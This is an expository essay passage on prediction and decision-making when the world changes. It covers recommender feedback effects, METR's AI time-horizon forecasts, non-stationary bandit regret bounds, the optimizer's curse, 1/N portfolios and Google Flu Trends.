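The clearest recent evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a study of a short-video platform's campaign in which celebrities urged users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of the campaign's videos for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

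Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little data that could reveal the mistake. Once the campaign supplied that data, the recommender showed these users more celebrity content, and they stayed up to watch it.

Because the platform assigned users at random, there is little doubt that the campaign increased use. The reason is less certain, since the campaign might also have changed what people wanted to watch. To separate the two explanations, Luo and colleagues examined which kinds of video users later received and how the effect varied with users' earlier exposure. The patterns fit their explanation, but the platform did not run the campaign with the recommender's learning turned off.

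Evidence from other settings is more mixed. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils may fail to graduate, so that staff can help them. If the help works, pupils should be less likely to fail once the system has flagged them. Perdomo and other researchers looked for this effect but could not reliably rule out that the system made no difference. In elections, a published probability might draw voters to the favourite or persuade the favourite's supporters to stay at home. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that news moves both voters and prediction market prices, and that no existing study has isolated the effect of the prices.

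### Planning for the reaction

Many researchers reply that engineers should model how people respond to predictions and adjust the system accordingly, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the mitigation view. The onion ministry could do so after two seasons. A forecast of 0 led to a rise of 10, and a forecast of 10 led to a fall of 2. If the relation is a straight line, its slope is −1.2, and in the third season the ministry can publish about 4.5, the forecast that would come true, instead of alternating between forecasts that are too low and too high.

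This reply refutes the claim that reactions make prediction impossible in principle, but it requires data that can reveal the reaction. If a bank always charges the same interest rate to people with the same income and debts, its records cannot show whether a group defaulted because of its debts or because of the rate, since the two never varied separately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that engineers can often separate such effects if they record every prediction and randomise some of them. But a bank may be unwilling to set interest rates at random, and a central bank can hardly randomise its policy.

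Even suitable experiments may include too few deployments to show how forecasts affect prices. Suppose the weather adds a random error to onion prices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ministry's estimate of the slope after two seasons then has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the ministry cannot tell whether a high forecast raises prices or lowers them. It would need a hundred seasons of alternating between forecasts of 0 and 10 to reduce that standard deviation to 0.2. By then farmers might well have stopped trusting the ministry. The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't account for this loss of trust, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, however often people have seen it.

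The ministry's calculation also assumes that the reaction follows a straight line. Engineers can avoid assuming a shape by trying many different models and comparing the results, but this is slow. For one such method, with ten adjustable parameters, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall can take about 4,000 times as many deployments. Assuming a shape is much quicker, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that even a wrong assumption can give better results when data are scarce. However, collecting more data will not remove the error caused by a wrong shape.

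Some reactions are missing from the model because nobody has thought of them. The designers of a sleep campaign might have allowed for users who obeyed the reminders, ignored them or found them annoying, but they would not have allowed for a reaction by the recommender itself. Now that Luo and colleagues have described this reaction, another platform can test for it before running a similar campaign.

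## What learning theory proves about changing processes

If the onion ministry used a hundred seasons of data, most of the data would be out of date. Data from only the last five seasons would be current, but one bad summer could ruin the estimate. Everyone who learns from a changing process has to choose how much old data to use. Mathematicians have worked out how well a learner can do with the best choice, and some of their results apply to every possible learner.

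### How much of the past to use

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the current average of some quantity and estimates it by the mean of the last n observations. Each observation includes random noise with variance s². The noise partly cancels out in the mean, so it adds only s²/n to the expected squared error. But if the true average rises by d at every step, the observations are about n/2 steps out of date, and the estimate is too low by about dn/2. Squaring this lag and adding it to the noise gives

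expected squared error ≈ s²/n + d²n²/4

The table shows both parts for s = 1 and d = 0.01.

| Observations used | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.000 | 25.001 |

The error is smallest, at about 0.055, when n is the cube root of 2s²/d², which is about 27. Using 1,000 observations makes the error about 450 times as large. If the average did not drift, 1,000 observations would reduce the error to 0.001, and more data would reduce it further.

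She can do better if she recognises the drift and fits a straight line to all 1,000 observations. Her expected squared error, using the line's latest value as her estimate, is then about 0.004. But the line works this well only if the slope stayed constant. If the slope can change too, she again has to decide how far back to look, this time to estimate the slope.

### One trend and three forecasts

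People who forecast AI progress have this problem with the slope of the trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, each using models from a different starting year. Extending the three trends for one year from the highest horizon in its table, 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, gives very different forecasts.

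| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The trend since 2019 covers the most models, but METR used older estimates, from a smaller set of tasks, for those before 2023. The trend since 2024 best reflects how models are built now, but it is based on only a few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the trend since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which would put the one-year forecast between 26 and 57 hours. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

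Forecasts can be too low or too high. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-term trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the trend since 2024 as the current rate, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If that is right, extrapolating from the most recent data will soon produce forecasts that are too high.

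New measurements have not settled the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a little over two months after Opus 4.5, the three trends implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the new model's horizon at 12 hours on all of METR's tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects the difference comes from a handful of optimisation problems at which the model is unusually good. The same analysis describes a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by more than those of older ones. Correcting it in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the forecasts in the table are somewhat too high.

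METR's test tasks have changed along with the models. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and is 89 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated list of results, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The forecasts of 37 and 93 hours are far above that limit, so these tasks cannot show which is closer. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

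### Counting the cost of change

METR can test any model it has access to, whatever it predicted beforehand. In a bandit problem, by contrast, a player learns about an arm only by playing it. Forgetting old data therefore does more harm, because the player has to return to arms that looked bad to find out whether they have improved.

Researchers measure this loss by regret, the reward a benchmark policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal when rewards change. Suppose one arm pays $1 with probability 0.8 for 500 rounds and 0.2 for the next 500, and the other arm does the reverse. Always playing the better arm wins $800 on average, while playing either arm throughout wins $500. A learner who wins $700 has a regret of $100 against always playing the better arm, and of minus $200 against playing a single arm throughout.

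*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) used the more demanding benchmark, which gives dynamic regret. It limited the total change in rewards with a "variation budget", V, without assuming any particular pattern of change. The amount of the budget a bandit uses is the largest change in any arm's average reward between one round and the next, summed over all rounds. The example above uses 0.6, all of it at round 501. Two arms that drifted from 0.8 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.8 over several hundred rounds would use the same amount.

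They proved that for K arms and T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy has

worst-case regret ≥ C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on K, V or T. The worst case is the most damaging sequence of average rewards that the budget allows. When rewards do not change, good policies can keep regret to the order of √T, even if the arms are almost equally good. Ignoring the constants, √T is 1,000 for a million rounds and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

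Under both rates, average regret per round still falls towards zero if V stays fixed while T grows, though more slowly than in a stationary problem. If V grows in proportion to T, so does regret, and no policy can guarantee that its average regret per round will fall towards zero. This happens, for example, when an arm's average reward moves up or down by 0.001 every round, which uses a budget of T/1,000.

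### Why no policy can do better

In the proof, an opponent sets the arms' average rewards. He divides the T rounds into equal batches. At the start of each batch, he picks one arm at random and sets its average reward to 1/2 + ε and the others' to 1/2. Because he picks afresh each time, what the player learned in earlier batches doesn't help her find the good arm in the current one.

The opponent makes ε as large as he can without letting the player identify the good arm in time. Distinguishing an average of 1/2 + ε from one of 1/2 takes roughly 1/ε² plays, so in a batch of B rounds he sets ε to about 1/√B. The player picks a wrong arm in a substantial share of the rounds and loses ε each time, so she loses on the order of B × 1/√B = √B per batch. There are T/B batches, so her total loss is about T/√B.

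Shorter batches would increase the learner's regret but would also use more of the budget. Each change of the good arm uses ε, so T/B batches use about (T/B) × (1/√B). Setting this equal to the budget V gives a batch length of about (T/V)^(2/3). Substituting that length into T/√B gives V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is the bound apart from a factor that depends on the number of arms.

With a million rounds, two arms and V = 1, the batches are 10,000 rounds long, and the good arm pays 0.51 on average against 0.50 for the other. If the player divides a whole batch equally between the arms, the difference between their average payments has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the true difference. Even if she knows when each batch begins, alternates between the arms for 3,000 rounds and then stays with whichever has paid more, she picks the wrong arm 29% of the time. She loses about 35 per batch,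 or 3,500 over the 100 batches. If the same arm had been good for the full million rounds, she could have tested for 55,000 rounds and lost less than 400 in total.

The batch length depends on drift in the same way as the forecaster's best n. If the budget V is spread evenly over the T rounds, the drift per round is d = V/T. The factor (T/V)^(2/3) in the batch length is then d^(−2/3), and the best n, the cube root of 2s²/d², is also proportional to d^(−2/3). If the drift becomes eight times as fast, both the batch length and the best n fall to a quarter of their previous values.

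### Starting again on a schedule

Besbes and colleagues also found a policy that comes close to the bound. At fixed intervals, it discards what it has learned and restarts. Between restarts, it uses an older method called Exp3, which keeps a weight for each arm. Exp3 usually picks arms with probability proportional to their weights, but sometimes picks one with all arms equally likely. After each reward, it raises the weight of the arm it played, and raises it more if that arm was unlikely to be picked, to make up for how rarely such arms are played. For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the policy restarts about every 11,150 rounds.

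The algorithm's guaranteed regret matches the lower bound except for constants and a small factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. Besbes and colleagues tested it on two arms whose average rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, with 20,000 repetitions for each setting. With a fixed variation budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When they let the budget grow almost in proportion to T, regret grew in proportion to T.

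The same rate appears in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which situations the learner faces next. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound that grows as T^(2/3) and presents a restarting algorithm that nearly reaches it. One application is a learner whose opponent is also slowly learning, so that each is part of the other's changing environment. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) finds the same two-thirds power, in the number of attempts, for tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. Both the costs and the consequences of actions may change in these tasks, and the paper's algorithms estimate the two separately and discard old estimates of them on separate schedules.

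A restarting schedule depends on V, which nobody knows in advance. Mao and colleagues built a version that learns a suitable schedule as it runs, but its guarantee includes a term that grows as T^(3/4). Chen and Luo's version also works without knowing V. It runs tests and restarts when they fail. The algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of attempts if the environment changes only a few times, and otherwise as the two-thirds power of that number. The lower bound still applies to both versions if the environment keeps changing.

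### When the change is known but the plan is not

So far, the difficulty has been finding out what changed. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) assumed that the decision-maker is told exactly what changed, and asked how long it would take to work out the consequences.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in several steps. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action and the probability of moving from one state to another. A computer has already calculated the value of the best plan. Then the probabilities change for one action in one state, making one possible next state more likely and another less likely.

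Papadimitriou and Peng proved that when a problem changes repeatedly, the average time a computer needs for each update to its answer may be nearly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in the plan. A problem described by 30 yes-or-no facts already has about a billion states. The result holds even if the computer only has to report the approximate value of the best plan from the starting state. Any faster method would sometimes fail to distinguish a problem whose best plan earns at least a quarter of the maximum from one in which no plan earns more than a hundredth.

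The proof relies on the problem of finding out, given two collections of n sets each, whether any set in one collection contains a set from the other. Computer scientists believe that this takes roughly n² steps, about as long as checking every pair. Papadimitriou and Peng build one collection into the decision process and add the other's sets one at a time through small changes. The best plan has a high value only when a set from one collection fits inside a set from the other. Adding all the sets takes not much more than n changes, so if each update took far fewer than n steps, a computer could solve the set problem faster than computer scientists believe is possible.

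That belief rests on the strong exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no method for solving a basic family of logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination of answers. Most specialists accept it, but nobody has proved it.

Adding a new action is much easier to handle than changing an existing one. When an action is added, the update time depends on the length of the plan and the accuracy required, not on the number of states. A new action, such as a newly opened road for a delivery company, can raise the value of a state but never lower it, because the decision-maker can ignore the action. An algorithm can therefore wait to update until a value has risen noticeably, which can happen only a limited number of times. When an existing action changes, as when traffic changes on an old road, values can go up and down indefinitely.

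Papadimitriou and Peng caution that a worst-case result never settles how well deep learning methods will perform, since such methods often do well on problems that are hard in theory. They also suggest that restarting may be preferable to updating, as in the bandit policies, though here the reason is the amount of computation required rather than the age of the data.

### Which processes allow learning

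The results on regret assume a limit on how much the process changes. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies what can be proved without that limit. In its setting, a fixed rule gives every input its correct label, and only the process that produces the inputs changes. For example, a doctor might have to learn which skin marks are dangerous while the mix of patients shifts in any way. A learner succeeds if its average error on future inputs approaches zero as its training data grows, whatever the correct rule is.

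Hanneke found exactly which processes make this possible for a learner that stops receiving labels after training. However the possible inputs are divided into an endless list of categories, the share of future inputs from categories not yet seen must shrink to zero as the record grows. Every stationary process meets this requirement, and so do many others. For example, suppose a clinic treats children for one day, adults for the next two, children for the next four, and so on. The proportion of children never settles, but the process meets the requirement if the clinic sees a limited number of medical conditions.

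A process can also be perfectly predictable even though no learner can succeed on it. If the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the next input is always known. But each number is new, and if every labeling rule is possible, the labels of earlier numbers give no information about the label of the next one.

For any process that passes, some learner succeeds even if it never updates after training. But Hanneke proved that when inputs can vary continuously, no single learner of this kind succeeds on every process that passes. A single learner can succeed on all of them if it keeps adjusting to new inputs, even without their correct labels. That learner fails only on processes where every other learner with the same information would also fail. Hanneke remarked that few of the learning methods then in common use made such adjustments.

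Hanneke also proved that when the number of possible inputs is infinite, no consistent statistical test can determine from data whether a process meets the condition. A test is consistent if its chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. A process that has produced only familiar inputs for a million steps may produce only new ones from then on, and a process that has produced only new inputs may start repeating old ones. Unlike O'Donnell's similar claim about ergodicity, Hanneke's result is a theorem.

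The theorem does not rule out tests of narrower questions. The statistician could have told from her record that her coin had changed, but she could not have been certain from any record how it would behave from then on. Hanneke's positive results apply only as the record grows without end, and do not show how many examples a learner needs. They also assume that the correct label for a given input never changes, which excludes concept shift.

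### How much the worst cases matter

Besbes and colleagues derive their bound by assuming an opponent who divides the total change allowed in the rewards into many small changes, each just too small to detect in time. An engineer's system may not face such an opponent. If the best arm changes only a few times, other policies keep regret to the order of √T. Many real changes also follow a pattern, like the busy Fridays at the sandwich shop, and a learner who knows the pattern doesn't need to discard old data.

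This objection is right about typical problems, but each of these improvements depends on knowing something about the change, or on the change being mild. Protecting against the worst case also increases losses when nothing changes. The player who tests both arms afresh in every batch loses about 3,500 over a million rounds even if the same arm is good throughout, because 99 times she throws away what she has learned. She could have lost fewer than 400 if she had trusted the arms to stay the same. Whether the protection is worth the extra loss of 3,100 depends on how likely the arms are to change, which she may not know.

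Liu and colleagues object to the benchmark used to measure dynamic regret. Suppose that in their two-armed bandit, the machine picks a new probability for the second arm, 0 or 1 with equal chance, before almost every round. Past rewards then barely help predict the next one, so the best strategy is to play the first arm and earn about 80 cents a round. The benchmark is a player who knows each new probability in advance and earns an average of 90 cents. Even an optimal player without that knowledge therefore has a regret of nearly $100 over 1,000 rounds, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

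Comparing players with the best single arm can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the machine picks a new probability only once in many thousands of rounds, a good player can follow the second arm while it pays and return to the first when it stops, earning almost 90 cents a round. The best single arm earns 80 cents a round in the long run. A player who earns 82 cents has negative regret and appears to do very well, although she is missing most of the available gain.

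Liu and colleagues' examples are consistent with the theorem about variation budgets. A bandit whose second arm jumps between 0 and 1 about every other round uses a budget of around T/2, and the theorem already implies regret proportional to T for a budget that large. But the examples change how to interpret that regret. The opponent's batches would defeat even a player who knew exactly how he chose the rewards, so her regret measures the value of information she could not have had.

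When engineers compare two policies on the same problem, the benchmark cancels out, and the policy with the lower regret is the one that earned more. But the benchmark matters when they decide whether to keep looking for a better policy, because a regret of $100 over 1,000 rounds may mean either that a better policy could earn another $100 or that no policy could earn more.

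## When simple rules beat optimisation

Engineers often try to improve a policy by making the model more detailed or comparing more options. Both can make the policy worse when the model is estimated from limited data. A detailed model may fit chance patterns in the data that will not recur, and a search through many options tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high.

### Fitting accidents in the record

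Suppose a café owner wants to predict her lunch sales on each weekday. The true averages, which she does not know, are 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13 from Monday to Friday. Sales vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3. She can calculate a separate average for each weekday or use one average for all five.

Statisticians split the error of such estimates into bias and variance. Imagine many owners of identical cafés who each apply the same rule to their own records. Bias is the gap between the average of their estimates and the true value, and variance measures how widely their estimates spread around that average. For each weekday,

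expected squared error = bias² + variance

With four weeks of records, a separate average for each weekday uses only four days. It has no bias, but its variance is 3²/4 = 2.25. A single average uses all twenty days, so its variance is only 3²/20 = 0.45, but it is too high for Mondays and too low for Fridays. Its squared bias averages 0.5 over the five weekdays. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.95, less than half that of the separate averages.

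| Rule | Error after 4 weeks | Error after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One average for every day | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| A separate average for each weekday | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| A compromise between the two | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The separate weekday averages become better than the single average after about 15 weeks. The compromise starts from the single average and moves part of the way towards each weekday's own average, by 22% after four weeks and 78% after a year. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is a form of regularisation, which restrains a flexible model so that it follows the data less closely. These are the best possible percentages, which a real owner would have to estimate.

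She cannot choose between the first two rules by checking which fits her record better, because separate averages always fit at least as well. If a tour group happened to come in on two of the four Tuesdays, the Tuesday average would rise and she would prepare for busy Tuesdays. This mistake is called overfitting. A fairer test is to calculate the averages from some weeks and check them on others.

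### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a manager compares projects that are all worth zero, and her estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking project will appear to be worth 0.85 with three projects, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

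Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any true values. It compares the project the manager picks with the one that is truly best. The project she picks has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so her error (the estimate minus the true value) is at least as large for that project as for the truly best one. Her estimates are unbiased, so her average error for the truly best project is zero. Her average error for the project she picks is therefore zero or more.

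The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ more in value. If three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, she picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.21. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the original paper's 0.22 and 0.05 because the simulation behind them was faulty. Errors that the options share also do less harm, as when an oil company compares several ways to develop one field and a mistake about the amount of oil raises or lowers all the estimates together.

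*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, points out that an inflated estimate does not make the choice a bad one. The manager with three worthless projects loses nothing by picking one over another, unless she pays 0.5 for it or some of her estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a company knows that its current supplier is worth 1 and considers ten new suppliers, each worth 0, whose values it estimates with a standard error of 1. At least one new supplier will look better than the current one 82% of the time.

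Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. If the company expects the values of new suppliers to have a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, Bayes' rule multiplies each newcomer's estimate by 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. An estimate would then have to exceed 5 to displace the current supplier, which almost never happens. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. A company that has tried many suppliers can base the prior on how they turned out, but one making its first decision of this kind has to guess.

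Reinforcement learning programs also overestimate values when they keep choosing the action with the highest estimated value and learning from that estimate. In 2010 the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, one for picking the action and the other for valuing it, so that an overestimate in one is not repeated in the other.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face both problems at once. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the mix of assets that best balances expected return against variance. If μ is the list of expected returns above the safe interest rate and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, the best amounts to invest are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. The 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, requires no estimates.

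A small error in an estimated return can greatly change Markowitz's optimal portfolio. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula gives weights of 635% of her wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second, which she would have to borrow and sell. Her true expected return is still 8%, but its standard deviation rises from about 20% to 26%.

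DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's original method, Bayesian versions that shrink the estimates, versions that forbid negative holdings, and mixtures of these. Each month, they used the previous 120 months of returns to estimate each model's inputs, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They measured the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), the safe return that an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, and the amount of trading.

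None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division on any of the three measures. The 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original method.

| Assets | Equal division | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 |
| International stock indexes | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 |
| US stocks grouped by size and book value | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

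An investor who knew the average returns and covariances for the whole period in advance would have gained a great deal by optimising. If she had optimised using only past data, she would have done worse in every dataset than if she had divided her money equally among the assets. Her holdings would also have been absurd, at times with more than 100,000% of her wealth in one stock index.

Shrinking the estimates helped only a little. Some of the best results came from ignoring expected returns and choosing the portfolio with the lowest variance, with no negative holdings allowed. This method had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of six datasets, but three of those four differences could have been due to chance.

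DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need in order to win on average. If only the expected returns are unknown, the number of months M must satisfy

M > N / (S*² − S²)

where S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S is that of equal division. The number of assets is on top because each one adds another return to estimate, and the expression underneath measures how much there is to gain. For the US stock market, they used ratios of about 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, the formula gives 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. With 50 assets it gives about 6,170 months, and having to estimate the covariances as well adds to both figures.

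*The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes a popular version of this result by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who says that an investor with fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data. That figure depends heavily on how much optimising could gain. If the optimal portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and the 1/N portfolio had one of 0.20, an investor with 25 assets would need only a little over 200 months. Gigerenzer's figure also applies to Markowitz's original method, which few professionals use without adjustments, though simulations in the 2006 draft suggest that the adjusted versions need long records too.

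### Better forecasts for the optimiser

In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied that such comparisons had given the optimiser poor forecasts. If stocks did worse than cash over the past five years, a method that extends recent averages will predict that they will keep doing worse. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) repeats this criticism and adds that dividing equally means treating all information about returns, risks and correlations as worthless.

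The original study built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 datasets. Some minimised variance and ignored expected returns. Others estimated each asset's expected return from its average over a long period before the test began, or over a record that grew as the test went on. The optimised portfolios generally outperformed equal division among the assets. Two of the study's three authors work at State Street, a financial company with an interest in the answer, but others can check their method.

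The two teams agree that optimisation performs poorly mainly because of its estimates of expected returns, but they disagree about how much the remedies help. DeMiguel and colleagues had tried minimising variance and using a growing record, and found little improvement. The teams used different datasets, which may explain part of the disagreement. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark that any more complicated method ought to beat, and never recommended it as an investment strategy.

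Later research has favoured compromises like the café owner's third rule. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined equal division of a portfolio with several optimising methods, in proportions chosen to reduce the expected loss, and the combinations beat equal division in most of their tests.

Machine learning can also produce good results with far more adjustable parameters than Markowitz's method has. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu reported in 2020 that portfolios based on machine-learned forecasts of US stock returns sometimes performed twice as well as leading regression-based strategies. They penalised complexity and tuned their models on years kept out of the fitting. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker later found that much of the profit from such methods came from stocks that are difficult to trade, and that reasonable trading costs reduced it further. This is a reason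 to doubt the size of the profits, but it does not suggest that a simpler forecast would have been more accurate.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a service that estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The engineers searched 50 million queries for those that best matched official figures on doctor visits, and combined 45 of them into a model. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures on data from 2007 and 2008 that the engineers had not used for fitting. The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google expanded it to about 160 queries, and from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 weeks out of 108. Google updated the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

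Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates of the share of doctor visits related to flu with a rule that uses one number, the share in the most recent official report, which is a week old. The rule predicts that this week's share will be the same. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

There are several possible reasons why Google's flu model gave wrong estimates. Google's engineers had trained it on years when flu came in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. People also searched for flu because they had seen it in the news, which raised the estimates without any rise in illness. Because Google kept the details of the model secret, nobody outside the company can say how much each reason contributed.

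Other results in the same paper make simplicity look less important. A regression that adjusts the latest figure using two numbers, refitted every week, was about as accurate as the rule. The official figures are revised after their first release. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first versions, which a forecaster would have had at the time, the average error was 0.24 percentage points for the regression, 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google, though the rule still did better than the regression on a measure based on the median week. Repeating the figure from a year earlier is just as simple as repeating last week's, but it had an average error of 0.73, nearly twice Google's.

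Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the study does not distinguish simplicity from adaptability. The comparison between last week's figure and last year's supports her, because both rules use one number but only last week's figure responds quickly to a new outbreak. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* proposes a second simple rule that carries the latest trend forward, adding a little complexity to follow change better.

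### Whether complex methods need a stable world

Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the flu study, has spent decades studying fast and frugal heuristics, his term for quick rules that deliberately ignore most of the available information. One of them, take-the-best, helps people decide which of two options scores higher on something they cannot observe. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is a capital, then whether either has a major airport, and so on from the most reliable clue to the least. She bases her guess on the first clue that differs between the cities and ignores the rest.

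Ignoring the other clues sometimes doesn't change the choice. Suppose the best formula gives a city 4 points for the first clue, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The later clues can't outweigh an earlier one, because 2 + 1 is less than 4. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as the formula, and the person only needs to know the order of the clues.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain the success of such rules with an "unstable-world principle". Complex algorithms do well at chess, Go and face recognition, where the future resembles the past, but simple heuristics do better when conditions can change unexpectedly, as in business or policing. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite William Sherden, who found in a 1998 review that economists were better than simple rules at forecasting government spending, which is very stable, but worse at forecasting volatile interest rates.

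The principle fits the flu results, but instability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple rule to do better. The café's sales followed fixed probabilities, yet the single average was better for the first 14 weeks. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated asset returns from a distribution that never changed. With 25 or 50 assets, estimation error left Markowitz's method with a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division even after 6,000 months of data.

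In an unstable world, a more complex method may adapt better than a simple one. The forecaster predicting a process whose average rose steadily did much better by fitting a line than by averaging over a long period, although the line has one more parameter. A method's performance depends on whether it can represent the change that occurs and whether there are enough data to estimate that change.

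### Choosing the simple rule

Every simple rule relies on assumptions, even if it has no parameters to estimate. Repeating the latest observation is ideal for a random walk but poor for independent draws around a fixed average. The latest draw and the next one both contain noise, so the expected squared error is about twice that of forecasting the average.

An investor who divides her savings equally leaves most of the decision to whoever drew up the list of assets. She will have 80% in stocks if her pension plan offers four stock funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it offers one stock fund and four bond funds. Many of the assets in DeMiguel and colleagues' datasets were already broad portfolios of stocks, so equal division spread the money over many companies.

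Someone also has to pick the rule before the results are known. A researcher who tries twenty simple rules on old data and reports the winner faces the optimiser's curse, like the manager with many projects. Katsikopoulos and colleagues mention a checklist by the historian Allan Lichtman that, by their account, had correctly predicted every US presidential election since 1984. They wrote before the 2024 election, in which Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win. One miss does not discredit the checklist, but a rule that had failed earlier would probably not have appeared in the paper.

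Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 97 published comparisons, in which complex forecasting models increased error by 27% on average. Researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the simple method wins, because that result is surprising, or when their own new method wins. Forecasting competitions are better evidence because entrants submit forecasts before they see the outcomes. In Spyros Makridakis's fourth competition, which used 100,000 time series, the winner combined a traditional smoothing formula with a neural network. Entries that used only machine learning did worse than an average of three simple smoothing methods. In the fifth, held in 2020 on Walmart's sales data, the leading entries used machine learning.

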